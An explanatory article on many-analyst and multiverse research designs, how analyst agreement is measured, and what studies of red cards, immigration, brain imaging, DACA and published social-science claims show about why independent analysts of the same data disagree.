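# Which conclusions about AI hold when many independent analysts study the same question

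## What many-analyst designs are and how agreement is measured

In many-analyst research, an organiser gives several people or teams the same data or the same question and compares the answers they reach separately. This shows how far a conclusion depends on who did the analysis. Researchers developed the method in fields such as medicine, psychology and neuroscience, and now apply it to questions about artificial intelligence (AI), where data are often limited and experts often disagree widely.

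A case from surgery shows why researchers use many-analyst designs. In 2019 the journal *Surgery* published two papers, a month apart, on whether putting the appendix in a retrieval bag before removing it through a small incision prevents infections. Both teams used the 2016 records of the same American database. Fields and colleagues studied 11,475 patients and found that using the bag was associated with 40% fewer infections inside the abdomen, according to Physician's Weekly. Turner, Jung and Scarborough (2019), in *Utilization of a specimen retrieval bag during laparoscopic appendectomy*, studied 10,357 patients and found no significant link with infections at the surgical site. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, considered both analyses reasonable and attributed the opposite conclusions to the teams'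 choices about which patients to include, which outcomes to measure and which other variables to adjust for. Analytic variability means differences that come from analysts' choices rather than from differences in the data.

### The designs

In a many-analyst study, independent analysts or teams receive the same data and question, and each chooses its own method, as 29 teams did in a 2018 study of soccer referees. Aczel and colleagues trace the idea to 1857, when four scholars separately translated an unfamiliar Assyrian inscription to test whether anyone could really read the script. Their versions matched almost perfectly. Independence is still the main rule. Aczel and colleagues recommend that analysts not discuss their work with one another until all have submitted a first report, and that organisers keep their expectations to themselves. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) puts the volunteer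 work in one large study at roughly 27 person-years. This amount of labour helps explain the interest in using AI agents as the analysts, as in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026).

A multiverse analysis needs only one team, which runs every reasonable combination of analytic choices and reports all the results. Four choices with two options each make sixteen analyses. The method's weak point is that the same team decides which options are reasonable. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites the methodologists Del Giudice and Gangestad, who argue that most multiverse analyses never justify the alternatives they include. A many-analyst study leaves that decision to the analysts, so it captures what researchers actually do but misses any sound method that none of them picks.

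Other designs suit questions that no existing dataset can settle, such as most questions about the future of AI. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities or numerical estimates for the same list of questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. Aczel and colleagues used a variant of this method to produce their guidance. They asked 50 methodologists to comment on a draft, and 48 of them then rated ten recommended practices on a nine-point scale. The organisers had decided in advance that a practice reached consensus if the middle half of its ratings lay within two points of each other. All ten practices did so on the first vote. Aczel and colleagues suggest this may be because the experts had already helped to shape the draft. Agreement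 in other Delphi studies may have a similar explanation.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to choose questions or tests that should separate their views. It can succeed without anyone changing their mind, if the participants find out exactly where they disagree. In a wording experiment, researchers put differently phrased versions of a question to comparable groups, usually formed at random. If the content is the same or nearly the same and the groups still answer differently, the gap is a framing effect. Differences between individuals are noise in this design because it tests the effect of wording.

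### Four things analysts can agree on

"The analysts agreed" is an incomplete report, because an analysis has several outputs, and analysts can agree on one and disagree on another. Two of these outputs are the direction of an effect (positive or negative) and its size. A third is the verdict, a statement such as "supported" or "not supported", which an analyst reaches by applying a verdict rule to the numerical estimates. When a question involves several options, their ranking is also an output.

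In this invented example, three analysts receive the same school records and estimate how many points each of three tutoring programmes adds to a test score. Every analyst counts a programme as supported if the 95% interval for its effect, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is entirely above zero.

| | Programme A (95% interval) | Programme B | Programme C | Verdict on A | Ranking |
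|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | +4 (1 to 7) | +3 | +1 | Supported | A, B, C |
| Analyst 2 | +5 (−1 to 11) | +2 | +1 | Not supported | A, B, C |
| Analyst 3 | +12 (8 to 16) | +15 | +6 | Supported | B, A, C |

All three analysts estimate that every programme helps. Analysts 1 and 2 estimate nearly the same effect for programme A, while analyst 3 estimates a much larger one. Analysts 1 and 3 support A, but analyst 2 has a wider interval and cannot rule out zero effect. Analysts 1 and 2 agree on how the programmes rank, and analyst 3 differs. A headline that read "two of three analysts support programme A" would be accurate, but it would hide that those two disagree about whether A is the best choice. Which kind of agreement matters depends on the decision. A school that can fund only one programme needs a stable ranking, even if the size of the effect is uncertain, while a school deciding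 whether A is worth its cost needs to know the size.

The split between size and verdict occurs in real research. Two teams used the same British database of patient records to ask whether bisphosphonates, which are drugs for weak bones, raise the risk of cancer of the oesophagus. Green, Czanner and colleagues, in *Oral bisphosphonates and risk of cancer of oesophagus, stomach, and colorectum* (2010), estimated a relative risk of 1.30, meaning 30% more cancer among users, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.66, and concluded that the risk was higher. Cardwell and colleagues, in the journal *JAMA* the same year, estimated 1.07, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.49, and concluded that there was no significant association. Each team's best estimate lies inside the other's interval. The verdicts differ because one interval narrowly excludes 1, the value for no effect, while the other includes it.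 Wright, Schofield and colleagues, in *Bisphosphonates and Risk of Upper Gastrointestinal Cancer* (2012), similarly observed that the intervals overlap so much that both results could be consistent with a similar risk.

Some newer work reports these outputs separately. *When AI Analysts Disagree* lists both how often re-analyses agree with the sign of a published result and how often the published claim survives. For one finance study, its two figures for sign agreement (100% and 68%) are well above the corresponding figures for survival (67% and 20%).

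### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

When analysts give ranges as well as single answers, there are two sources of uncertainty to keep apart. Each analyst is unsure of his or her own answer, and the analysts differ from one another. The two add up exactly:

total variance = average within-analyst variance + variance of the analysts' central answers

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The total in the equation is the variance of the pooled forecast, which is the distribution produced by picking an analyst at random and then drawing a value from that analyst's distribution. The equation is exact if each central answer is a mean and approximate if the central answers are medians.

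Take three forecasters who estimate an economy's growth rate in 2040, in percent a year.

| | Central answer | Standard deviation | Own variance | Squared distance from the group mean (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Forecaster 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecaster 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | | 2 | 6 |

The within-analyst variance is 2 and the between-analyst variance is 6, for a total of 8, so disagreement accounts for three quarters of the uncertainty in the pooled forecast. If each forecaster kept the same central answer but stated a standard deviation three times as large (3, 3 and 6), the average within-analyst variance would rise to 18 and the total to 24. Disagreement would then account for only a quarter of the total, even though a chart of the three central answers would look the same.

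In the first case, each forecaster is fairly sure but they cannot all be right, so it is worth finding out what each of them knows or assumes that the others do not. In the second, the pooled forecast would still be wide even if the forecasters agreed on a central answer, because most of the uncertainty is about the world. Economists have separated these two sources of uncertainty in forecasts of AI's effect on growth and employment.

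Neither term reveals a mistake that everyone makes. If all three forecasters rely on a growth series that is two points too high, all three central answers rise by two points and the variances don't change.

### How many independent analysts a group is worth

Averaging many answers helps because individual errors tend to cancel, but they cancel less when they run in the same direction. The effective number of analysts measures this loss. It is the number of fully independent analysts whose average would be as accurate as that of a group with correlated errors.

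The formula takes three steps. Let each of n analysts make an error with variance v, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The error of the group's average answer then has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). For m fully independent analysts the same quantity would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective number of independent analysts as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of analysts and r is the correlation among them. Nine analysts count as nine if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. Kohli (2026) uses this formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which measured a correlation of 0.44 among nine AI models choosing the better of two responses. The nine models therefore counted as about two independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44)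 = 1.99).

Recruiting more analysts of the same kind barely helps. With r at 0.44, a hundred of them would be worth 2.24 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.27. Keeping the original nine but halving the correlation to 0.22 would make them worth about 3.3. It is therefore better to look first for analysts who were trained differently or who use different evidence.

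Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) stress in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number summarises a loss of independent information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. The evidence on whether panels are more accurate than single judges is mixed. Kohli's panel did little or no better than its best member, whereas in *SynthAVE* (2026) a panel of 21 AI judges, equivalent to fewer than three independent ones, outperformed every individual judge on it. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of judges, the measured average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

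The estimates in a many-analyst study are also dependent because they all come from one dataset. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that they therefore share the same sampling error. Seventy teams analyzing one dataset provide less evidence than seventy studies with separate data. Even if the teams' methods had nothing in common, their average would converge on what that dataset implies, which may be some way from the truth.

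### Agreement and truth

Kohli's nine models also made many of the same errors in another test, where they judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other on 1,000 items. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time, and someone who saw only the votes could not have told which of those unanimous answers were wrong.

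People can share errors because they took the same courses, read the same influential paper, or trust the same flawed records. The retrieval-bag studies are vulnerable to flawed records. Skeptical Scalpel, a blogger for Physician's Weekly, notes that the database's entries on bag use come from surgeons' dictated accounts of their operations, which may not always be accurate. If the entries are wrong, a hundred more teams could analyse them carefully and still agree on the wrong answer. Agreement among the four Assyrian translators was stronger evidence, because people guessing separately would be unlikely to produce the same wrong text. But if they had all learned from one faulty dictionary, their versions would have matched nearly as well.

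Kohli could count the shared errors because he had an answer key, which many-analyst studies usually lack. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) raises this problem with the soccer referee study: readers can see that the teams' conclusions diverge but cannot tell which, if any, are correct. The effective number of analysts has the same problem, because r is a correlation of errors and nobody can compute an error without knowing the truth. For a forecast about 2040, the organisers can measure the spread of answers now but will have to wait to measure the errors. Convergence is still some reason for more confidence, as Aczel and colleagues hold, and how much depends on how many separate routes led to the answer.

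Disagreement can mislead too, because analysts who seem to contradict each other may be estimating different things. An analysis's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. Fields and colleagues' 40% figure was for infections inside the abdomen, while Turner and colleagues counted all infections at the surgical site, including shallow ones. Some of the difference between the two papers may therefore come from their estimands, and better statistics would not remove it. Even within a single analysis, Green and colleagues found that the relative risk of oesophageal cancer was 0.93 for patients with one to nine bisphosphonate prescriptions and 1.93 for those with ten or more. Two analysts asked whether the drugs raise the risk could therefore give opposite answers while both reading the data correctly.

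Organisers can make analysts' results easier to compare by narrowing the question, but this hides differences in how analysts would interpret it. Aczel and colleagues compare "Is happiness age-dependent?" with "Are young people more happy than old ones?" The first question lets each analyst decide what to compare, which reveals how differently competent people understand it but makes their results hard to compare. The second makes the results more comparable but gives analysts less opportunity to show that they would have defined the terms differently. Both effects are stronger if the organiser also defines "young" and "happy".

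## Studies in which many research teams analysed the same data

The two retrieval-bag papers drew opposite conclusions from one database, which shows that analysts' choices can matter. Two papers are too few to show how much results usually vary or whether one of them is an outlier, but many-analyst studies with dozens of teams can show both.

### Red cards and immigration

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match, and the referee often has to judge whether a foul was deliberate. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two raters who did not know the research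 question scored skin tone from photographs, which were available for about three quarters of the players.

The organisers compared the results as odds ratios, meaning the odds of a red card for a player at the dark end of the skin-tone scale divided by the odds for a player at the light end. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Most were closer together than this range suggests, since the middle 15 were all between 1.21 and 1.39. Of the 29 estimates, 27 were above 1. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

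The count of 20 teams against nine is a poor guide to the size of the effects they estimated. The team with the largest estimate, 2.93, was one of the nine that found no significant effect, because its 95% interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. Another team estimated only 1.03, but its interval was so narrow (1.01 to 1.05) that the effect was significant.

Before the final analyses, each team received comments on its method from about five other teams, none of which had seen its results. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that this should, if anything, have brought the teams closer together. It also made the final answers less independent than a strict many-analyst design requires. The 29 teams still used 21 different sets of control variables, the other factors that an analysis adjusts for. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the rest did, and so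 did teams whose methods their peers rated highly. Researchers still dispute what caused the spread. After discussing all the results, 78% of the analysts agreed that the effect was positive and its mechanism unknown.

Teams agreed much less on the sign of the effect in a study of immigration. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The survey had six questions about such policies, and teams could measure immigration as immigrants' share of the population or as the change in that share. Most teams ran a dozen or more models, and 71 teams produced 1,253 usable estimates. Slightly more than half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter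 were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive.

The teams' conclusions also differed. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each measure of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in total. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in the other 12. Teams with similar estimates sometimes reached different conclusions because they interpreted those estimates differently. All teams could revise their work after seeing everyone else's results, but none did.

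Breznau and colleagues tried harder than earlier organisers to account for the spread. They catalogued 166 decisions in the teams' models and tested whether the 107 that at least three teams had made could predict the results. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most 1.2%. In total, 95.2% remained unexplained. This figure measures how poorly the catalogued decisions predict which estimates are high and which are low. It is not the share of uncertainty about immigration that analysts cause. When the researchers considered only differences between teams, and not those among one team's own models, the unexplained share was 82.4%.

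Part of the spread may also come from the task the teams were given. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses rather than one, since support for pensions and support for the unemployed are different outcomes. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They were not trying to find the best test of the hypothesis.

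### Verdicts that split more than the results behind them

Brain imaging teams can reach opposite answers from similar intermediate results. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. The teams had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each linking activity in a particular brain region to a feature of the gambles. Each team used its laboratory's usual method, and no two teams used the same one.

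The teams came close to agreement on four of the nine hypotheses: 84.3% reported a significant result for one, and only 5.7% did for each of three others. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% of teams reported a significant result. On average across all nine, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (50% would be an even split). At least four teams found a significant result for even the least supported hypotheses, so an author who wanted a positive result could have found a respectable method that produced one.

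Each team also submitted the statistical map behind its answers, which shows the strength of the evidence at every point in the brain before the team applies a significance cut-off. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly similar maps but still gave different answers. Part of the disagreement therefore came from how strong teams required the evidence to be and where they drew the region's borders. These choices were not the only cause, because the answers varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cut-off and one set of borders to every team's map. Pooling the maps worked better and revealed significant activity somewhere in the brain for eight of the nine hypotheses.

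Researchers in the field overestimated how many teams would report significant results. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran two markets, one for members of the analysis teams and one for outsiders, in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The average prediction was 60% among team members and 69% among outsiders, but the true share was 37.1% or less for eight of the nine hypotheses. Team members still ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, while outsiders did not.

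### A second kind of error

A standard error, the uncertainty that papers normally report, measures how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to the next if the method stayed the same. In *Nonstandard Errors*, finance researchers Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) argue that variation between researchers adds further uncertainty, which they call nonstandard error. They measure it as the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the estimates, and compare it with the standard error. For the 29 red-card estimates, the interquartile range would be 0.18.

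In this study, 164 teams tested the same hypotheses on 17 years of trading in contracts tied to a European share index. In a 2021 working paper, Menkveld and colleagues described the nonstandard errors, which measure how much estimates vary across teams, as similar in size to the standard errors. A paper that reported only its standard error would then leave out a comparable source of uncertainty. The teams underestimated how much their estimates differed.

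These results are somewhat more encouraging about quality control than the red-card study's. Menkveld and colleagues found that the spread shrank as teams went through stages of peer review, and that it was smaller for work that was easier to reproduce or rated more highly by reviewers. In the 2021 version, they called the link with ratings and reproducibility weak, so better reviewing would probably narrow the spread but not remove it.

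### A random sample of published claims

One weakness of all four studies is that their organisers picked the question. Someone who wants to show that analysts disagree has a reason to choose complex data and a hypothesis open to several readings, so the results could be worst cases. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) examined more ordinary findings, using a random sample of articles from 62 journals in fields such as economics, psychology, political science and education. (Aczel and Szaszi had also worked on the 2021 guidance for many-analyst studies.) The team selected 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, took one claim from each, and had at least five people re-analyse the original data behind it. In all, 457 analysts completed 504 re-analyses.

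Each analyst worked alone on two tasks. The first tested agreement on whether the data supported the published claim. Analysts could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion. The second tested agreement on the size of the result. Analysts had to produce one statistical result for comparison with one result in the original paper. For this task the organisers sometimes specified which data to include or which measure to use, but never which statistical model.

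To compare sizes across 100 different studies, Aczel and colleagues converted results to Cohen's d. In its basic form, d is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores within the groups:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose pupils who take a reading course score 20 points higher on average than pupils who don't, on a test with a standard deviation of 50 points. Then d is 0.4, close to the median of 0.43 for the original studies. Aczel and colleagues decided in advance to count two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. Here, 0.05 is 2.5 points, so a re-analysis would match the original if its estimate of the difference was between 17.5 and 22.5 points.

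By this standard, 134 of the 396 re-analysis estimates that the organisers could compare (34%) matched the original. With a tolerance four times as wide, which in the example would accept any gain from 10 to 30 points, the share rose to 57%. Every estimate fell within the narrow tolerance in only five of 95 studies (5%), and within the wide one in 23%. Some of the scatter may come from the conversion to d, which rests on assumptions that do not suit every analysis. The conversion seems unlikely to account for most of the scatter, because 43% of estimates missed even the wide tolerance.

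The conclusions held up better. In 74% of the 504 re-analyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original study. In 24%, the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% (11 re-analyses), the analyst found an effect in the opposite direction.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every re-analyst agreed with the original conclusion. The earlier 34% is a separate result about the size of individual estimates.

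Unanimity becomes less likely as more analysts study each claim. If each re-analysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, five analysts would all agree with it on about 22% of claims (0.74⁵), and ten analysts on about 5%. The actual figure of 34% is higher than 22%, which suggests that dissent was concentrated on some claims. A majority of analysts agreed with the original on 80 of the 100 claims.

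### Experiments and observational studies

Aczel and colleagues found that analysts agreed more on experiments than on observational studies by all three measures. In an experiment, researchers decide who receives a treatment, whereas in an observational study they only record what happens and must then decide which other differences between people to adjust for.

| | All studies | Experiments | Observational studies |
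|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original | 34% | 44% | 28% |
| Re-analyses with the same conclusion as the original | 74% | 82% | 69% |
| Claims on which every re-analyst agreed with the original | 34% | 47% | 27% |

A plausible reason is that experiments leave fewer choices to the analyst, because the researchers have already controlled the conditions and usually measure fewer variables. But the comparison is exploratory, and the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. Even among the experiments, more than half had at least one re-analyst who did not agree with the original study.

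Other features that readers might take as signs of reliability made little difference. Sample sizes were similar for estimates inside and outside the tolerance. This makes sense, because a larger sample reduces random error but leaves the analyst with just as many choices. Results did not differ greatly between economics, political science and psychology. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to match the original, but this is a weak test because most analysts rated themselves near the top of the scale.

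The re-analysts also tended to find smaller effects than the original authors. Leaving out extreme values, the average d was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the re-analyses. Aczel and colleagues leave open whether the original authors leaned towards large effects, the re-analysts towards small ones, or both. They suggest that preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the results, would shrink this gap by making it harder to pick the most flattering method. They expect it to do little to reduce the spread between analysts, since each could register a different plan. The immigration study supports this, as its teams had to submit their plans before running their models and their results still varied.

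### How far the 2026 results reach

Most claims in the sample had only five re-analysts, too few to show the full range of defensible answers. Even where all five supported a claim, a sixth might not have, so the 34 unanimously supported claims are not necessarily robust.

The re-analysts were also not independent of the original authors, because they had read the published paper. Aczel and colleagues chose this deliberately, fearing that hiding the methods would also remove what analysts needed to understand the claim, because many papers mix their theory with their methods. Analysts who have already seen a figure or method tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring, which would make agreement look higher than it would be among analysts who had not read the paper. Some analysts may instead have been inclined to differ from the paper, since scientists gain more from saying something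 new than from confirming an old result.

The analysts were volunteers who chose which studies to work on, and Aczel and colleagues asked them to pick those closest to their expertise. The sample excluded studies whose data the organisers could not obtain and studies whose published results they had tried and failed to reproduce with the original method. If researchers with fragile results are less willing to share data, the remaining studies would be more robust than average, which would reduce disagreement. Errors by re-analysts would increase it, although other participants reviewed the analyses for unacceptable choices.

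### Direction is more stable than size

Across these studies, analysts agreed on the direction of an effect much more often than on its size. About two thirds of the re-analysis estimates in the 2026 study fell outside the narrow tolerance, but only 2% of re-analysts concluded that the effect ran the other way. In the red-card study, the largest estimate was more than three times the smallest, but only two of the 29 estimates were below 1. A reader who has only one published analysis, on AI or any other topic, therefore has more reason to trust the direction of the effect than its size.

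The 2% figure makes the direction of effects look somewhat more stable than it is. Aczel and colleagues included only claims for which the original authors had reported a statistically significant effect in a stated direction, which excluded questions where the direction was unclear from the start. The 24% of re-analyses with no effect or an inconclusive result may also include some estimates in the opposite direction that were too uncertain to count as a reversal.

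The immigration study is the clearest exception, with significant results in both directions. More than half of its estimates did not differ significantly from zero, and a small change in method can flip the sign of an estimate close to zero. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because about two fifths of the estimates were significant in one direction or the other. The range of outcomes and immigration measures available to the teams may also have contributed. In the brain-imaging study, for two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that ran opposite to those of the main group. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues traced four of these reversals to models that did not separate the response to a possible gain from the brain's general response to the task. They could find this cause only because every team had shared its map and described its method. Researchers have since repeated the red-card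 and immigration studies with AI agents as the analysts.

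## Why analysts of the same data disagree

When teams get different results from identical data, the causes must lie in what they did with the data, because sampling chance cannot explain the differences. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* lists five causes: an ambiguous research question, different measures of the same concept, different data preparation, different statistical models, and unnoticed mistakes. Other researchers have looked for causes in the analysts themselves, mainly in their beliefs and skill.

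### Different readings of the question

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl blame the spread on vague research questions. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) later tested this explanation. The question in the soccer study, for example, has at least four readings. Read literally, the question is only whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, and an analyst should then adjust for nothing else. It could also be whether referees discriminate, treating two players differently when only their skin tone differs. An analyst should then adjust for factors such as playing position, since defenders tend to get more red cards. Some teams instead looked for the model that best predicted red cards and checked whether it included skin tone. Others deliberately used unorthodox methods to add variety to the crowd's results.

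A control variable that helps answer one interpretation of a question can bias the answer to another. A player who gets a red card misses the rest of that match and at least the next one, which leaves less time to score goals. Goals are therefore partly a result of red cards. Controlling for goals may improve a prediction of who gets red cards, but it distorts an estimate of discrimination.

A multiverse analysis can show how much spread remains once the reading is fixed. For the discrimination reading, age, height and weight can each be left out of a model, entered as a straight line or entered as a curve. Position also has three options. A model can include club, country or neither, and it can include or omit the share of games won. These choices give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models. Their odds ratios are all above 1, with a median of 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31. Their standard deviation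 is only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of ambiguity. Two teams with estimates near 2.9 account for most of the 0.45, and the typical teams' estimates were already close together. The 486 models also start from one prepared dataset, so they leave out any spread from data preparation or mistakes. The ten teams whose reports clearly show they were studying discrimination make a fairer comparison. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, which still suggests that a shared question helps analysts agree.

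Analysts can reach similar estimates that are all wrong. The data here lack, for example, the exact number of minutes each player spent on the field. An unmeasured factor correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the link between the two statistically insignificant. Players with darker skin were also less likely to get yellow cards, which is hard to explain if referees were generally biased against them.

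### Data preparation and research design

Huntington-Klein and Portner had 146 research teams do the same task three times under progressively tighter instructions. Every team used the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, to estimate how Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected the chance that eligible people worked full-time. DACA is a 2012 American programme that gave temporary work permits to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children.

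In the first stage, teams chose their own research design. In the second, the organisers defined the eligible and comparison groups and told teams to compare how full-time work changed in each group after 2012. In the third, teams kept that design but used a dataset the organisers had already cleaned, and were told not to clean it further or drop anyone from it.

| Stage | What the organisers fixed | Interquartile range of estimates (percentage points) | Interquartile range of sample sizes | Statistically significant estimates |
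|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question and data source | 3.1 | 295,187 | 78% |
| 2 | Also the groups to compare | 4.0 | 29,144 | 60% |
| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 | Almost 0 | 64% |

The ranges for the estimates give more weight to teams that reported smaller standard errors. Without the weights, the ranges are 3.7, 4.3 and 2.7 points, which is the same pattern.

The spread of estimates grew slightly at stage 2 and shrank only when teams received cleaned data, which suggests that ambiguity was not the main cause of disagreement. But stage 2 was a weaker test than the organisers intended, because most teams did not apply the new definitions exactly and so were still studying somewhat different groups of people. Fewer than a third matched every criterion for the eligible group. Some deviations were as small as including people who had arrived at age 16, when the rule required arrival before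 their 16th birthday. The teams that matched every criterion tended to get larger estimates, similar to those that most teams reached at stage 3.

Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that data cleaning is a major source of variation. The evidence supports this for typical teams but not for the extremes. At stage 3, one team still reported that DACA cut full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another reported an increase of 65 points. Because of such outliers, the standard deviation stayed at about 10 points throughout, and none of the planned tests showed a significant fall in the variance of the estimates. Every team also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the convergence. The organisers accidentally left one eligibility rule out of the stage 1 instructions, which makes the first two stages harder to compare.

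Some choices that reviewers usually examine closely mattered less. Across 435 submissions, teams used 333 sets of control variables, but which controls they included had little effect on the estimates. How they modeled a control mattered more. Estimates averaged 5.8 points when teams modeled the effect of age as a straight line and 2.4 points when they adjusted for each age separately. These patterns may not hold for other questions. Together, the type of statistical model, the use of survey weights and the method for calculating standard errors explained about 16% of the variance in estimates at stage 1 and 2% at stage 3.

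### Prior beliefs

The organisers of the immigration study found that researchers' beliefs and expertise explained almost none of the variance in their estimates. One organiser, Nate Breznau, later reanalysed the data with the economist George Borjas and reached a different conclusion. Before starting their analyses, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used these answers to sort the 71 teams into 31 that favoured immigration, 9 that opposed it and 31 in between.

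Borjas and Breznau found that teams tended to get results in line with their views on immigration. Among the estimates from teams opposed to immigration, 11.9% were significantly negative, meaning that immigration reduced support for social programmes. The figure for teams in favour was 2.8%. The raw averages were close, at −0.019 for opposed teams and 0.014 for teams in favour on a standardised scale. The gap grew to 0.085 after adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skill, experience and size. A gap of that size would move a team from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd.

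Five choices accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted gap:

- whether to merge the questions about different social programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which accounts for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

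No single choice mattered much, but some combinations gave unusually high or low estimates. Only teams opposed to immigration used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only teams in favour used those with the highest.

Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis missed this link between teams' views on immigration and their estimates because it adjusted for the teams' modelling choices. Such an adjustment compares teams that made the same choices, so it hides any effect that views have through those choices. For example, if supporters of immigration tend to choose a measure that gives higher estimates, a comparison limited to teams that chose it would show no difference between supporters and opponents, even if their views were the reason for the choice.

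Auspurg and Brüderl dispute the new finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026). They reproduced the published numbers but argue that these depend on a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they included those estimates, the link was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they constructed and weighted the estimates as the original study did. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reply that there was no coding error and that the critics offer no new evidence that would require a correction.

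Both sides ran a multiverse analysis and got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau found a significant link between beliefs and estimates in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant link in 81 of 84 models. The three exceptions were the model that Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants. Each side chose which models were reasonable enough to include.

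Only nine teams opposed immigration, which is probably too few to settle the matter. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory and note that nobody assigned beliefs at random, which limits any claim about cause. Some researchers may also have hidden their opposition to immigration because the organisers would see their answers. Even if the link is real, it accounts for little of the disagreement. The model behind the 0.085 gap explained only about 7% of the variance in the estimates, and that includes the effects of discipline, skill, experience and team size.

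### Skill and mistakes

Neither the soccer study nor the study of 100 published claims found less disagreement among better analysts, as would be expected if disagreement came mainly from weak ones. In the 100-claim study, results were much the same whether based on analysts' ratings of themselves or ratings by others. Peer evaluators scored a subset of the re-analyses, and those rated medium quality agreed with the original conclusion somewhat more often than those rated high quality. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* leaves open whether this difference is noise or arises because more sophisticated analysts use a wider range of methods.

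Huntington-Klein and Portner separately analysed whether researchers' characteristics predicted the results those researchers reported. The two chose different outcomes, methods and characteristics, but both found no strong link with occupation, experience or demographics. The only relevant difference was that users of the programming language R reported outliers more often than users of the statistics package Stata.

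The results across the three stages are also evidence against a lasting tendency, from either skill or belief, for some teams to produce higher estimates than others. A team with such a tendency should have stayed high from one stage to the next, but teams' estimates in one stage were a poor guide to their estimates in the next. The correlation was 0.20 from stage 1 to stage 2 and 0.08 from stage 2 to stage 3. The changing instructions may have hidden consistent habits, however.

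Peer review had no consistent effect on the DACA estimates either, although teams did not have to satisfy their reviewer and most submitted no revision. In the finance study, by contrast, estimates moved closer together over several rounds of feedback. The immigration study's reviewers, who saw descriptions of the methods but no results, gave the highest average scores to teams with moderate views. Borjas and Breznau caution that this may reflect a preference for conventional methods, which are not necessarily the most accurate.

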